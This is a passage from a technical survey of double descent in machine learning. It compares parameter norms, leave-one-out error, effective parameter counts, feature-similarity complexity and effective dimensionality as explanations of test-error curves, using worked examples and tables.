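Regularization can reverse the relation between norm and test error. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared norm, and with the best penalty in the isotropic model, excess test error equals r² − N. A larger norm then always means a lower error, because a well-tuned penalty suppresses most of the noise and leaves coefficients that are largely signal. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the norm is the best measure of capacity, and these results suggest that its relation to test error depends on how the model was fitted.

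The singular values of the data matrix affect the norm, and they also determine effective parameter counts for this regression and the sharpness of its solutions. Later sections cover these other measures.

### Where a first descent comes from

In the isotropic example, there is no first descent. Test error rises from the first feature because the true function uses only the features that the model has. A model with ten features is fitted to a problem with ten true coefficients, and a model with a thousand features is fitted to a different problem with a thousand, though the signal strength is r² in both. Even a small model can therefore represent the true function, so below the threshold there is no bias and extra features only add variance.

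In practice, a narrow network is usually too simple. Hastie and colleagues represent this with a misspecified model, in which the labels also depend on features missing from the model. The signal from those features acts as extra noise during training and adds directly to the test error. The missing share of the signal shrinks as the model gains features. They assume it shrinks as (1 + g)⁻ᵃ, where a larger a means that the early features are more useful.

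Writing m = r²(1 + g)⁻ᵃ for the missing signal, the excess test error below the threshold becomes

excess test error = (s² + m)/(1 − g) − s².

The numerator falls with g and so does the denominator. Error falls at first if a is larger than 1 + s²/r², or 1.25 in the worked example. With a = 5, and with the same substitution in the other formulas, the curves are:

| g | Training error | Excess test error | Generalization gap | Squared norm |
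|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 1.17 | 3.04 |
| 0.4 | 1.05 | 1.91 | 1.86 | 4.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 10.62 | 11.50 | 14.29 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 11.43 | 12.43 | 14.53 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.02 | 4.02 | 3.01 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.33 | 4.33 | 1.33 |

Test error now shows a full double descent, followed by the same slow rise as before, which makes this example a much better test of the norm. Between g = 0 and g = 0.4, excess test error falls by half while the gap and the norm both rise. The norm therefore follows the gap during the first descent, as a complexity measure should under Jiang and colleagues' definition. Past g = 2, the gap and test error differ only by a constant and both rise, but the norm does not follow them.

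A model with missing features does not always show a first descent. In their 2020 paper, Belkin and colleagues take a target that depends on D features and fit a model to p of them, chosen at random. When D is larger than n + 1, test error rises from p = 0 up to the threshold, because each new feature recovers on average only 1/D of the signal, too little to offset the added variance. They call the first descent "degenerate" in this case, because the best model below the threshold has no features. If the model receives the most useful features first, which they call "prescient" selection, error can fall before it rises. In their example of this, the lowest test error occurs below the threshold.

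Random selection can produce a real first descent when the features overlap less. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, study features that are waves of different frequencies, sampled at D evenly spaced points. The model sees a random n of the D points and uses a random p of the D frequencies. With a total signal strength of 1 and noise s², the limiting error in the coefficients is

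1 − 2p/D + (1 + s²) × (p/D)(1 − p/D)/(n/D − p/D) for p < n,

1 − 2n/D + (1 + s²) × (n/D)(1 − n/D)/(p/D − n/D) for p > n.

The formula for p < n and the treatment of noise are new. The error dips before p reaches the threshold only when n/D is larger than (1 + s²)/2. Without noise, this means the model must train on more than half of the points. If it trains on 80% of them, the error starts at 1 with no frequencies, falls to 0.8 when the model uses 40% of the frequencies, becomes infinite at 80%, and falls to 0.2 when the model uses all of them.

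The difference from Gaussian features probably arises because waves of different frequencies are exactly uncorrelated over the full set of points. A model trained on most of the points therefore has nearly uncorrelated features, and adding another increases the variance only slightly. Xu and colleagues describe their result as a proof of degenerate double descent, but by their own formulas this description understates the result when n/D is large enough. Past the threshold, the error in their model only falls, unlike in the isotropic example.

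### Leave-one-out error

Leave-one-out error directly estimates how well a model will do on new data, which the norm indicates only indirectly. It is the average error on each training example when the model is fitted to all the others. Calculating it requires no separate test set, so it meets the formal definition of a complexity measure.

Done literally, this would mean training n models. For squared error and a model that is linear in its trained parameters, a shortcut gives the same answer from one fit. Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error*, use the formula

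leave-one-out residual = (label − fitted value)/(1 − A),

where A is the amount by which the fitted value for an example moves when its own label moves by one unit. A model that follows each label closely has A near 1, so even a small training residual becomes a large leave-one-out residual. When the model fits every label exactly, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Bachmann and colleagues handle this case by adding a small ridge penalty and working out the limit as the penalty goes to zero.

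In a random-feature model with one hidden layer, trained on a two-class version of the MNIST digits with n = 5,000, leave-one-out error closely followed test error as the width grew. Both spiked near a width of 5,000, where the model could first fit the training data.

They also proved that the spike must occur if the one direction in the space of labels that the model cannot fit is uniformly random. There is one such direction when the model can fit n − 1 examples but not all n. It is a vector of length 1 with one entry per example, and each example's leave-one-out residual has that example's entry as its denominator. Because the squares of the n entries sum to 1, some entries are almost certain to be tiny, and the leave-one-out error at the threshold grows without limit as n increases.

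The proof needs no assumption about how the labels depend on the inputs, and Bachmann and colleagues also found the spike with random labels. The assumption about a uniformly random direction is unlikely to hold exactly for real images, so the MNIST experiment is useful support. The theorem covers the error only at the spike.

Leave-one-out error estimates test error, so it should show the same curve, including the first descent. The match is good evidence that the estimator works, but it doesn't explain why wide models generalize. Subtracting the training error gives an estimate of the generalization gap. When the training labels are noisy, leave-one-out error estimates test error on equally noisy labels. Bachmann and colleagues' version for clean labels requires knowing the true label of every training example.

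The leave-one-out shortcut is exact only when the features stay fixed. Bachmann and colleagues tried it on pretrained image networks by retraining just the last layer on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. For ResNet18, the leave-one-out accuracy was 67.5% and the test accuracy was 67.2%. Pretrained features are more realistic than random ones, but the experiment did not vary the width, and most of each network stayed frozen.

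### What carries over to deep networks

Linear regression has a direct mathematical link to some very wide networks. If training barely changes a network's weights, the network behaves almost like a linear model in those changes, and gradient descent selects the minimum-norm solution. Hastie and colleagues stress that this holds only in such "lazy" training. Ordinary networks learn their features, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* notes that fixed-feature theories leave this learning out.

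The general explanation of the peak probably applies to neural networks too, since it matches Nakkiran and colleagues' intuition and the single peak in variance that Yang and colleagues measured. The effect of regularization also seems to carry over. Hastie and colleagues show that ridge regression with the best penalty always beats the minimum-norm solution in the isotropic model, which supports Jeffares and van der Schaar's view that good regularization can avoid the peak.

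Linear regression is a poorer model of where the variance in neural networks comes from. In linear regression, two runs of gradient descent from zero on the same data give the same answer, so all the variance comes from the training sample and its noise. In Cheng and Spiegel's networks, averaging over runs with identical labels removed the peak. Linear regression with fixed features has no variation between runs to average out, although a random-feature model does, because its features can differ from run to run.

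The late rise past g = 2 probably does not carry over to wide networks either. It comes from isotropic features, where each new feature brings its own share of the signal. Hastie and colleagues also study a model in which many features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables. In that model, adding features averages out the measurement noise, so test error falls throughout the overparameterized range. This is closer to what happens in wide networks, and it removes the main case in which the norm is misleading.

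The parameter norm is harder to interpret in a deep network than in linear regression. In linear regression with a fixed set of features, different coefficients give different functions. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it keeps every prediction the same but usually changes the norm. A peak in the norm of such a network could therefore reflect how training distributes the weights between layers, as well as any change in the learned function.

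## Effective numbers of parameters and the charge of circularity

The parameter norm of a deep network can change even when its predictions stay the same. An effective number of parameters avoids this problem because it measures how strongly the predictions depend on the training labels. Statisticians have long used such numbers to compare models whose plain parameter counts would mean little. In 2023, three researchers at the University of Cambridge used one to argue that, outside deep learning, double descent does not conflict with the textbook U-shaped curve. They started from the experiments that made double descent famous.

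### The experiments of Belkin and colleagues

Belkin and colleagues looked for double descent in several kinds of model, with the number of parameters, or something close to it, on the horizontal axis.

The clearest example is their random-feature model fitted to 10,000 MNIST digits, which used the minimum-norm solution past the threshold. Its random Fourier features are waves across the input space with random directions and frequencies. Test error and the norm both peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could not classify digits at all. With more features, its test error fell below the earlier minimum.

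The second example is a decision tree, which divides the inputs into regions called leaves and predicts the average training label in each. Belkin and colleagues first let a single tree grow more leaves until it fit the training data. It could not usefully grow further, so they averaged the predictions of an increasing number of fully grown trees, which makes a random forest. Test error peaked around the switch and fell as they added trees.

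They treated boosting in a similar way. Boosting adds small trees one after another, each fitted to the remaining errors. Once the boosted model nearly fit its training data, they averaged several such models, each built separately.

They also trained neural networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits. Test error peaked at about 50 hidden units, or near 40,000 parameters, which is the number of examples times the number of classes.

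### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, reran the experiments on trees, boosting and random Fourier features. They argue that each horizontal axis shows two ways of adding parameters, one after the other, and that the second descent begins where the axis switches between them.

This is easy to see with trees. Test error follows a U-shape or levels off as the number of leaves grows with the number of trees fixed, and it falls as the number of trees grows with the number of leaves fixed. Double descent appears only when an experimenter increases the number of leaves first and the number of trees afterwards. Curth and colleagues switched from adding leaves to adding trees at different points, and the peak moved with the switch. When they switched early enough, there was no peak. Boosting gave the same result, with boosting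 rounds in place of leaves.

Random Fourier feature models are harder to decompose because the experimenter seems to vary only the number of features. Curth and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step ignores the labels and compresses all the features into n new ones, where n is the number of training examples. The second step fits the labels to those new features by ordinary least squares. Up to n features, each extra feature adds a coefficient to fit. After that, the number of fitted coefficients stays at n, and extra features only improve the compressed set.

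They then separated the two effects by keeping fewer than n compressed features, the ones along which the data vary most. They could again move or remove the peak, and they produced several peaks by alternating between the two ways of adding parameters. Some of these models had a second descent without ever fitting their training data.

The argument is convincing for forests and boosting, where averaging is clearly a different operation from growing a tree, but it is weaker for random features. Curth and colleagues had to change the fitting procedure to move that peak, whereas someone who uses the minimum-norm solution at every size gets a peak at n without choosing to switch anything. Keeping only the strongest compressed features also regularizes the fit, because it drops the directions with the smallest singular values, which cause the explosion at p = n in linear regression. The experiment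 therefore shows that the peak depends on the fitting procedure, which is compatible with the earlier explanation of why the minimum-norm solution produces one.

Curth and colleagues leave open whether their argument applies to deep networks. It doesn't carry over directly, because increasing width seems to be a single way of adding parameters, and nobody switches to averaging at the interpolation threshold.

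### Counting by the weights on training labels

The second half of the paper replaces the raw number of parameters with an effective one. It applies to any predictor whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction at x = w₁(x) × label 1 + … + wₙ(x) × label n.

Statisticians call such a predictor a smoother. Least squares and nearest-neighbour methods are smoothers, and so are trees and forests once training has fixed their leaves. Curth and colleagues define the effective number of parameters over a set of inputs as

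n × the average of w₁(x)² + … + wₙ(x)² over those inputs.

The sum of squares is the squared length of the weight vector. Averaging it over the training inputs gives the training count, and averaging it over the test inputs gives the test count.

For example, a method that predicts the average label of the k nearest training examples puts a weight of 1/k on each of those k labels, so the squared length is 1/k and the count is n/k. With 100 examples, copying the nearest label gives a count of 100, averaging the five nearest gives 20, and averaging all 100 gives 1. For least squares with p features and p below n, the training count is exactly p.

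The definition also explains why averaging trees helps. Suppose two fully grown trees each copy one training label for a test input, and the labels come from different training examples. Each tree's weight vector has a squared length of 1. The average of the two vectors puts a weight of one half on each label, so its squared length is one half. Adding trees therefore raises the raw parameter count but lowers the test count, as long as the trees copy different labels.

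The training count does not reflect any of this once a model fits every example exactly. The prediction at each training input then puts a weight of 1 on that input's own label and 0 on the others, so the count is n for every such model. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) points out that the classical degrees of freedom, an older count based on how strongly each fitted value follows its own label, also equals n for all these models.

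Both groups trace the problem to the kind of error that classical statistics studied, which is the error in predicting new labels at the training inputs. A model that fits its data exactly repeats the old labels at those inputs, noise included, so its excess error equals the noise variance no matter how it behaves elsewhere. This kind of error therefore cannot show a second descent among models that fit their data exactly, and Curth and colleagues suggest that this is one reason statisticians did not notice the second descent earlier.

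In the reruns by Curth and colleagues, the test count rose as they added leaves, boosting rounds or fitted features, then fell once they switched to the other way of adding parameters. The effective model complexity of Nakkiran and colleagues, by contrast, should keep rising with size. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the test count, the second descent folded back under the first part of the curve, leaving several U-shaped curves.

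### Why the test count peaks when variance does

For linear regression, the peak in the test count follows from a short calculation. Suppose that each training label contains independent noise with variance s², and that the weights do not depend on the labels. Multiplying a label by w multiplies the variance of its noise by w², and independent variances add up. The variance of one prediction is therefore s² times the squared length of its weight vector. Averaged over test inputs, this gives

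average prediction variance = s² × test count / n.

The test count is therefore the variance in different units, and it has to peak wherever the variance caused by label noise does. The formulas in the previous section give the following values for 100 training examples, with isotropic features, a signal strength of 4 and a noise variance of 1:

| p/n | Training count | Test count | Excess test error | Generalization gap |
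|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 900 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 11 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

These are large-sample values. With exactly 100 Gaussian examples, the average test count at p/n = 0.9 is 1,000 rather than 900.

A model with 90 coefficients has a test count of 900, so "number of parameters" is a strange name for this quantity. Here, a count of 900 means that the model multiplies the noise variance by nine. Curth and colleagues scaled their definition so that the training count equals p, the number of coefficients, in ordinary regression, but the test count is not bounded by p for models that can put large positive and negative weights on the labels.

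The table also shows that the test count alone does not determine test error. A count of 100 goes with an excess error of 1 below the threshold and 3 above it. Between p/n = 2 and p/n = 10, the count falls to about a ninth while the error rises. The parameter norm, which is closely related to the test count, failed in the same way over this range. In this model, the expected squared norm is a signal term plus s² × test count / n. If the labels were pure noise, the norm and the test count would carry the same information.

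At small sizes, the test count tracks the gap better than it tracks test error. It rises from the first feature onwards, even when test error is falling, and so has a single peak, as the gap usually does. For well-specified least squares below the threshold, the gap is exactly s² × (p + test count) / n, which gives 1.5 at p/n = 0.5, as in the table.

Another limitation is that in linear regression the weights depend only on the inputs, so the test count is the same for clean labels as for random ones. The count measures how much a given amount of noise will hurt predictions, but the amount of noise has to be supplied separately.

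### A count defined by the gap itself

Patil and colleagues tie their count to the generalization gap from the start. They take as a reference a correctly specified least-squares model with d features and Gaussian data, whose expected gap is

s² × [d/n + d/(n − d − 1)].

This expression grows from zero to infinity as d goes from 0 to n − 1. Any other model's random-design degrees of freedom are the value of d at which the reference model would have the same gap. A model with a very large gap therefore has just under n degrees of freedom, however many parameters it has.

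They also define an "intrinsic" version, computed by training and testing the same procedure on labels that are pure noise, which removes the effect of bias. The two versions can rank models differently by complexity. In the example above, as p/n increases from 2 to 10, the full version rises from about 76 to about 80 because the gap grows, while the intrinsic version falls from about 59 to about 41 because the larger model amplifies noise less.

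For minimum-norm regression, Patil and colleagues prove that the noise-only version rises up to p = n and falls afterwards in large samples. They prove that the full version also peaks at p = n but do not claim that it always falls from there, and the example shows that it need not.

The noise-only version has a minimum score for models that fit their training data exactly. Such a model reproduces all of the noise in its training labels, so its gap on pure noise is at least s². By the formula, its score is then at least about 38% of n in a large sample. An extremely wide linear model that amplifies almost no noise therefore still counts as fairly complex, even though its test count is close to zero.

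In practice, Patil and colleagues calculate the full version by estimating test error with cross-validation, subtracting the training error, and dividing by an estimate of the noise variance. This works for any predictor, including ones that are not smoothers. But because the measure is calculated from an estimate of the gap between test and training error, it will follow that gap whenever the estimate is good, so a match between them is not evidence about what makes models generalize.

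### Extending the test count to neural networks

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, found a way to approximate a neural network's prediction as a weighted sum of its training labels, a form it does not obviously have. They describe the trained network as its random starting function plus the small changes made by each training step. For each step, they approximate the change in a prediction by multiplying each parameter's change by the prediction's current sensitivity to that parameter and summing the results. They call this the telescoping approximation.

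With squared loss, each step of gradient descent moves the parameters in proportion to the current residuals, the labels minus the predictions. The labels therefore enter each step linearly. If S is the table of weights on the labels for all the training inputs, the weights at any input x change according to

new weights at x = old weights at x + step size × k(x) × (I − S).

Here k(x) lists how similar the network's sensitivities at x are to those at each training example in the current batch, and I is the table in which the prediction at each training input depends only on that input's own label. Training starts with all the weights at zero. As the network comes to fit every label separately, S approaches I and the weights stop changing. The rest of the prediction comes from the random starting function.

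Jeffares and colleagues checked the approximation on a three-layer network trained to tell threes from fives in 1,000 MNIST images. At small learning rates, the error was negligible. It was also orders of magnitude smaller than the error of the usual "lazy" approximation, which keeps the sensitivities fixed. The method takes a lot of computation because it needs the sensitivities for every training and test example at every step.

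They then repeated one of Belkin and colleagues' experiments, which trains ReLU networks with a single hidden layer to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Test error showed double descent as the networks became wider. The training count rose throughout, but the test count fell past the interpolation threshold. They see this as evidence that larger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions on unseen inputs, and that double descent in deep learning is compatible with the classical U-shaped curve.

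The fall in the test count is a real finding, because no theorem guarantees it here. The similarities k(x) depend on the training path and therefore on the labels, which breaks one of the assumptions behind the variance identity. The test count could have kept rising with width, as the training count did.

It is less clear that the test count explains the peak. The identity covers only variance from label noise. In Cheng and Spiegel's networks, much of the peak came from differences between runs on identical labels, and some of those differences come from the random starting function, which the count leaves out. The two kinds of variance may well grow together near the threshold, but measuring only the test count could not establish this. The evidence also comes from small networks with one output and squared loss, whereas most classic double descent experiments used deep networks trained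 with cross-entropy.

In *Predicting generalization with degrees of freedom in neural networks*, Grant and Wu propose another measure inspired by degrees of freedom. It depends on the whole training procedure and can be approximated efficiently. They report that it correlates strongly with generalization performance in the double-descent regime, but this correlation does not show whether the measure follows test error or the generalization gap.

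### The charge of circularity

Allerbo and Schön object that these effective parameter counts are implicitly defined in terms of generalization error. If so, we should expect double descent to disappear when test error is plotted against them.

They prove their point for labels that are pure noise. Suppose that the training and test labels are all independent with variance s². A smoother's prediction then has nothing to do with the test label, so the expected squared error is the variance of the label plus the variance of the prediction:

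expected test error = s² × (1 + test count / n).

On such data, plotting test error against the test count must give a straight line. The connection is even more direct for Patil and colleagues' count, because the gap equals the test error past the threshold. Allerbo and Schön conclude that "by construction" double descent can never appear with either measure.

That conclusion goes too far for the test count. Real labels contain a signal, and test error then includes bias, which the count ignores. Take linear regression with 100 examples, a noise variance of 1 and a signal strength of 4, and suppose that the features arrive in an awkward order. The first 10 capture half of the signal, the next 30 are useless, and the 10 after that capture the rest. The formula for missing features in the previous section gives:

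| Features | Test count | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 2.33 |
| 40 | 67 | 4 |
| 50 | 100 | 1 |

Test error falls, rises and falls again while the test count only rises. Double descent can therefore occur when error is plotted against the test count, so its absence in Curth and colleagues' experiments was not guaranteed.

A narrower version of the objection still holds, though. If any two quantities rise and fall together around the same width, plotting one against the other removes the peak. In linear regression, the peak in test error is a peak in variance, and the test count is a rescaled variance, so the folded curve for random features adds little to the variance formula. Nor can it show that the U-shaped curve was right, because textbook authors meant a complexity that one could choose in advance, such as the number of features or the size of a tree.

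The best reply is that the test count does not use test labels. It needs only the training run and some unlabelled test inputs, so it can make predictions that turn out to be wrong. Curth and colleagues give an example of this use, in which they chose settings for boosted models that all had zero training error by picking a low test count. They describe the evidence as anecdotal. (The held-out inputs put it just outside Jiang and colleagues' definition of a complexity measure, but fresh inputs without labels are usually easy to get.)

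The other part of the reply is that the test count is meant to measure function complexity. Allerbo and Schön are right that function complexity isn't necessarily the same as model complexity. But a measure of how much the learned function changes in response to noise ought to be related to test error, and would be useless otherwise. The charge of circularity damages the claim that the test count makes double descent unsurprising, but does much less damage to the test count as a practical indicator, especially in neural networks, where its behaviour has been observed rather than proved.

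The two effective counts are also not interchangeable. In a small simulation with 20 training points, Allerbo and Schön found that adding trees to a forest lowered Curth and colleagues' test count but raised Patil and colleagues' count. This can happen if the forest's training error falls faster than its test error, which widens the gap between them, while predictions on new inputs become less noisy. Whether the forest counts as simpler then depends on whether complexity is judged by test error or by the gap.

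### Feature-similarity complexity

Allerbo and Schön propose a measure with no built-in link to test error. A model represents each input by a list of features. For a neural network, they use the sensitivities of the output to every parameter, the same quantities that appear in the telescoping approximation. Their feature-similarity complexity is

1 − the average squared cosine of the angle between the features of two random inputs.

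The complexity ranges from 0, when the features of all inputs point in the same direction and the model cannot adjust one prediction without adjusting all the others in proportion, to 1, when the features are all at right angles to one another and the model can adjust each prediction separately. An average squared cosine of 0.25 gives a complexity of 0.75.

The measure agrees with intuition in several standard cases. Allerbo and Schön prove that it rises with the degree of a polynomial kernel and with the number of splits in a tree. For nearest neighbours, it falls from 1 to 0 as the method averages over more of the training data. For forests, however, it moves in the opposite direction from the test count. Averaging different trees raises it because the combined model can treat more pairs of inputs differently. Both results are reasonable, since a forest is a more flexible model than a tree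 by this measure and a smoother function by the test count.

Allerbo and Schön then reran the experiments of Belkin and colleagues, mostly with 1,000 training examples and 10 repetitions, and plotted test error against their measure:

| Model and data | What the experimenters increased | Feature-similarity complexity | Double descent against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features, MNIST | Number of features | Rises | Survives |
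| Random forest, MNIST | Leaves, then trees | Rises | Survives |
| Neural network, MNIST | Hidden units | Lower for the wide, freshly initialized networks | Disappears |
| Neural network, CIFAR-10 cats and dogs | Hidden units | Eventually falls | Disappears |
| Boosting, CIFAR-10 cats and dogs | Maximum depth of the trees | Eventually falls | Disappears |

For random features and forests, this contradicts the claim that double descent comes only from using the wrong horizontal axis. For neural networks and boosting, it matches Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar's claim that larger models can end up simpler. Allerbo and Schön suggest that high-capacity models adapt to the data more easily and so do not need to become as complex.

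Feature-similarity complexity fails as an indicator of the gap for random features because it keeps rising after the gap has peaked, as one would expect model complexity to do. It falls in the two network experiments, but the disappearance of the second descent there depends partly on how the networks were set up and scored.

### The change of initialization in the MNIST networks

Belkin and colleagues started each network below the interpolation threshold with the trained weights of the next smaller one, plus small random weights for the new hidden units. Above the threshold, they started every network from random weights. Allerbo and Schön point out that the second descent in the MNIST experiment begins exactly at this switch, and say that the double descent there may well be an artifact.

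Belkin and colleagues had disclosed the scheme in their appendix, explaining that small networks are sensitive to their starting weights and can get stuck, so a larger network sometimes fits the training data worse than a smaller one. Reusing weights makes training error fall steadily with size.

The step-size schedule and stopping rule changed at the threshold, as did the starting weights. Below the threshold, Belkin and colleagues reduced the step size by 10% after every 500 passes through the data and stopped as soon as the network classified every training example correctly. Above it, they kept the step size fixed and always trained for 6,000 passes. Any of these differences could affect test error on either side of the peak.

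They did run a control on MNIST in which all the networks started from random weights. They describe the double descent there as "still clearly discernible", although the results varied much more between runs and training error no longer fell steadily. They do not say whether the control also removed the differences in step size and stopping. Allerbo and Schön's own CIFAR-10 experiment is better evidence against an artifact. They initialized every network randomly, and test error still showed double descent as the number of hidden units grew. Nakkiran and colleagues' results do not depend on reused weights either. The switch probably shaped the curve in the original MNIST figure, but it cannot be the general cause of double descent.

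Inheriting trained weights could also distort the complexity scores. Allerbo and Schön observe that complexity tends to rise during training after a brief initial drop. The inherited features have already gone through much of this rise, so the network would probably score higher than a similar one trained from scratch.

### Does the averaging over training matter?

Features change as a neural network or a boosted model learns, so the model has no single feature-similarity complexity. Allerbo and Schön calculate this complexity repeatedly during training and average the values, weighting each step by how much the training loss fell at that step, or by zero if the loss rose.

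They justify this with an extreme case in which a very simple model removes almost all of the training error and a very complex one then removes the rest. The result is almost the same as the simple model, so scoring it by its final complexity would be misleading.

The trouble is that the weighting also rewards speed. Complexity usually rises during training, and most of the fall in loss comes early. A network that learns quickly therefore gets most of its score from a time when its complexity was low. Invented numbers for a narrow and a wide network show how much this can matter:

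| Stage of training | Narrow: complexity | Narrow: fall in loss | Wide: complexity | Wide: fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Late | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Weighted average | 0.43 | | 0.35 | |

The wide network is at least as complex as the narrow one at every stage and ends up more complex, but its score is lower. If wide networks in the real experiments learn faster than narrow ones, as they often do, the measure could fall with width even though the complexity of the final features keeps rising. The weighting would then make the second descent disappear.

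The published results do not rule this out. Allerbo and Schön show how complexity changes during training only for networks with 20 hidden units, and they do not compare final complexities across widths. They also estimate each network's complexity from just 20 training examples, though averaging over seeds should help.

Allerbo and Schön's results add to the suspicion. Double descent still appears for random features and forests, where the weighting has no effect because the features do not change along a training path, but it disappears in all three experiments where the weighting has an effect. They attribute this difference to feature learning, and they may be right, but their experiments change feature learning and the weighting together. Plotting the final complexity at each width next to the weighted average would be an easy way to separate the two effects.

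## Curvature of the loss and effective dimensionality

Another way to judge a trained network is to change its parameters slightly and see how much the training loss rises. If large changes in most directions hardly affect the loss, the training data have determined only a few aspects of the network, however wide it is. Effective dimensionality quantifies this idea. Unlike feature-similarity complexity, it requires only the parameters at the end of training.

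### Flat and sharp directions

At the end of training, the slope of the loss is close to zero, so the effect of a small change in the parameters depends on curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, with one row and one column per parameter. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. Moving a distance d in a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λd².

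Suppose a model has three parameters and eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the first direction, 0.005 in the second and 0.00005 in the third. The first direction is sharp and the third is flat. Researchers use "sharpness" for several summaries of this curvature, including the largest eigenvalue and the rise in loss when all the parameters change at random.

Effective dimensionality counts the sharp directions, with partial credit for those in between:

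effective dimensionality = the sum over all eigenvalues of λ/(λ + z),

where z is a positive constant. With z = 1, the example gives 0.99 + 0.50 + 0.01 = 1.50.

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. Suppose that, before training, the position along each direction is uncertain with variance 1/z. The data reduce this variance to 1/(λ + z), removing a fraction λ/(λ + z) of it. In the example, the data remove almost all of the variance in the first direction, half in the second and almost none in the third. In ridge regression with penalty z, the sum of these fractions equals the classical degrees of freedom from the previous section.

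Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, tested whether moving a network's parameters in flat directions changes its predictions. They trained a small classifier with 2,181 parameters on two-dimensional data. Moving the parameters a distance of about 10 within the 500 flattest directions did not change the predicted label of any point, while moving them 0.1 within the three sharpest directions visibly changed the boundary between the classes. In a CIFAR-10 network with about 62,000 parameters, they moved the parameters in all but the 200 sharpest directions, and more than 99% of training and test images kept their predicted class.

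### ResNets of growing width

Maddox and colleagues then trained ResNet18s of different widths on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs with weight decay. Test loss showed double descent, but test error did so only when they corrupted 20% of the labels. Nakkiran and colleagues had found a peak in test error with clean labels, after much longer training.

Maddox and colleagues estimated about 100 of the largest eigenvalues for each network and added up their contributions, so their estimate cannot exceed about 100, however large the true effective dimensionality is. They argue that the omitted eigenvalues are too small to matter, but whether this is true depends on how many of them are well below z.

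Among networks with near-zero training loss, effective dimensionality and test loss both fell as width increased. Maddox and colleagues claim a match between the two only for these networks. The table gives their reported correlations for effective dimensionality and for the logarithm of the path norm, in networks with training loss below 0.1. The path norm combines the squared weights along every route from input to output.

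| Networks | Measure | Test loss | Test error | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18s, clean labels | Effective dimensionality | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| | Log path norm | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| ResNet18s, 20% corrupted labels | Effective dimensionality | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| | Log path norm | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| CNNs of varying width and depth | Effective dimensionality | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
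| | Log path norm | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Effective dimensionality correlates about equally well with test loss and the generalization gap. These are almost the same when training loss is near zero, so the correlations cannot show which one effective dimensionality follows. They also don't show that it is the best measure, because the log path norm has the higher correlation in six of the nine comparisons (before rounding). Maddox and colleagues prefer effective dimensionality because it comes with an explanation, and because they found the log path norm very sensitive to experimental details.

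Another flatness measure, based on how much random noise the parameters can tolerate, had a correlation of −0.84 with test loss on clean labels. Noise of a fixed size per parameter changes a wider network more in total, so this measure tends to rate wide networks as sharper. Evidence for effective dimensionality therefore doesn't support flatness measures in general.

### Below the threshold

Wilson's later paper, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes the whole curve for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. Effective dimensionality rises with width until the network can fit its training data, and then falls. It agrees with test loss only during the fall, since test loss improves during the first descent while effective dimensionality rises. Over the full range of widths, effective dimensionality is closer to the single-peaked shape expected of the generalization gap than to the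 shape of test loss.

The rise makes sense because when a model has far fewer parameters than examples, the data can determine nearly all of its few directions, so each new parameter adds almost one to the count. But neither paper compares effective dimensionality with the gap at widths below the threshold. Their similar shape is weaker evidence than a measured match, since the two could peak at different widths or rise at different rates.

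Maddox and colleagues also trained smaller networks on 3,000 points from two interlocking spirals. They could compute every eigenvalue because the largest network had only 6,000 parameters. As they added layers, test loss and effective dimensionality both showed double descent. As they widened a three-layer network from 1 to 30 units per layer, neither had a peak, and effective dimensionality was highest for the narrowest networks. They call these results a sanity check on the large networks, but the width test supports only the decline in effective dimensionality, not the rise before it.

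### The compression explanation

Why would a network with more parameters have fewer directions fixed by the data? Maddox and colleagues answer in terms of compression. If rounding may raise the loss by no more than 0.005 per direction, the earlier example needs an accuracy of 0.01 in the sharp direction but only 1 in the flat one. A solution with many flat directions can therefore be described in fewer digits. (A later section covers the bounds that turn short descriptions into guarantees about test error.)

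Wilson also offers a reason why wide networks would find flat solutions. Many settings of their parameters fit the data perfectly, and these all have the same loss. As the network grows, flat solutions take up a larger share of the volume of all solutions, so training is more likely to end in one.

Some evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) argues theoretically that larger models should be easier to store at low precision if their Hessian eigenvalues fall off quickly enough, and finds that the eigenvalues do. However, the advantage of larger models was not very pronounced with the paper's practical rounding method.

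In image classifiers, the count may fall with width simply because wider networks are more confident in the training labels. With cross-entropy loss, curvature shrinks as confidence grows. For two classes, it is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability given to the correct label. This factor is 0.09 at 90% confidence and about 0.001 at 99.9%. A wider network's eigenvalues can therefore fall even if no direction has become irrelevant to its predictions. Networks with a training loss below 0.1 can still differ greatly in confidence, so comparing widths at equal training loss would help separate the two explanations.

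### The count cannot fall in linear regression

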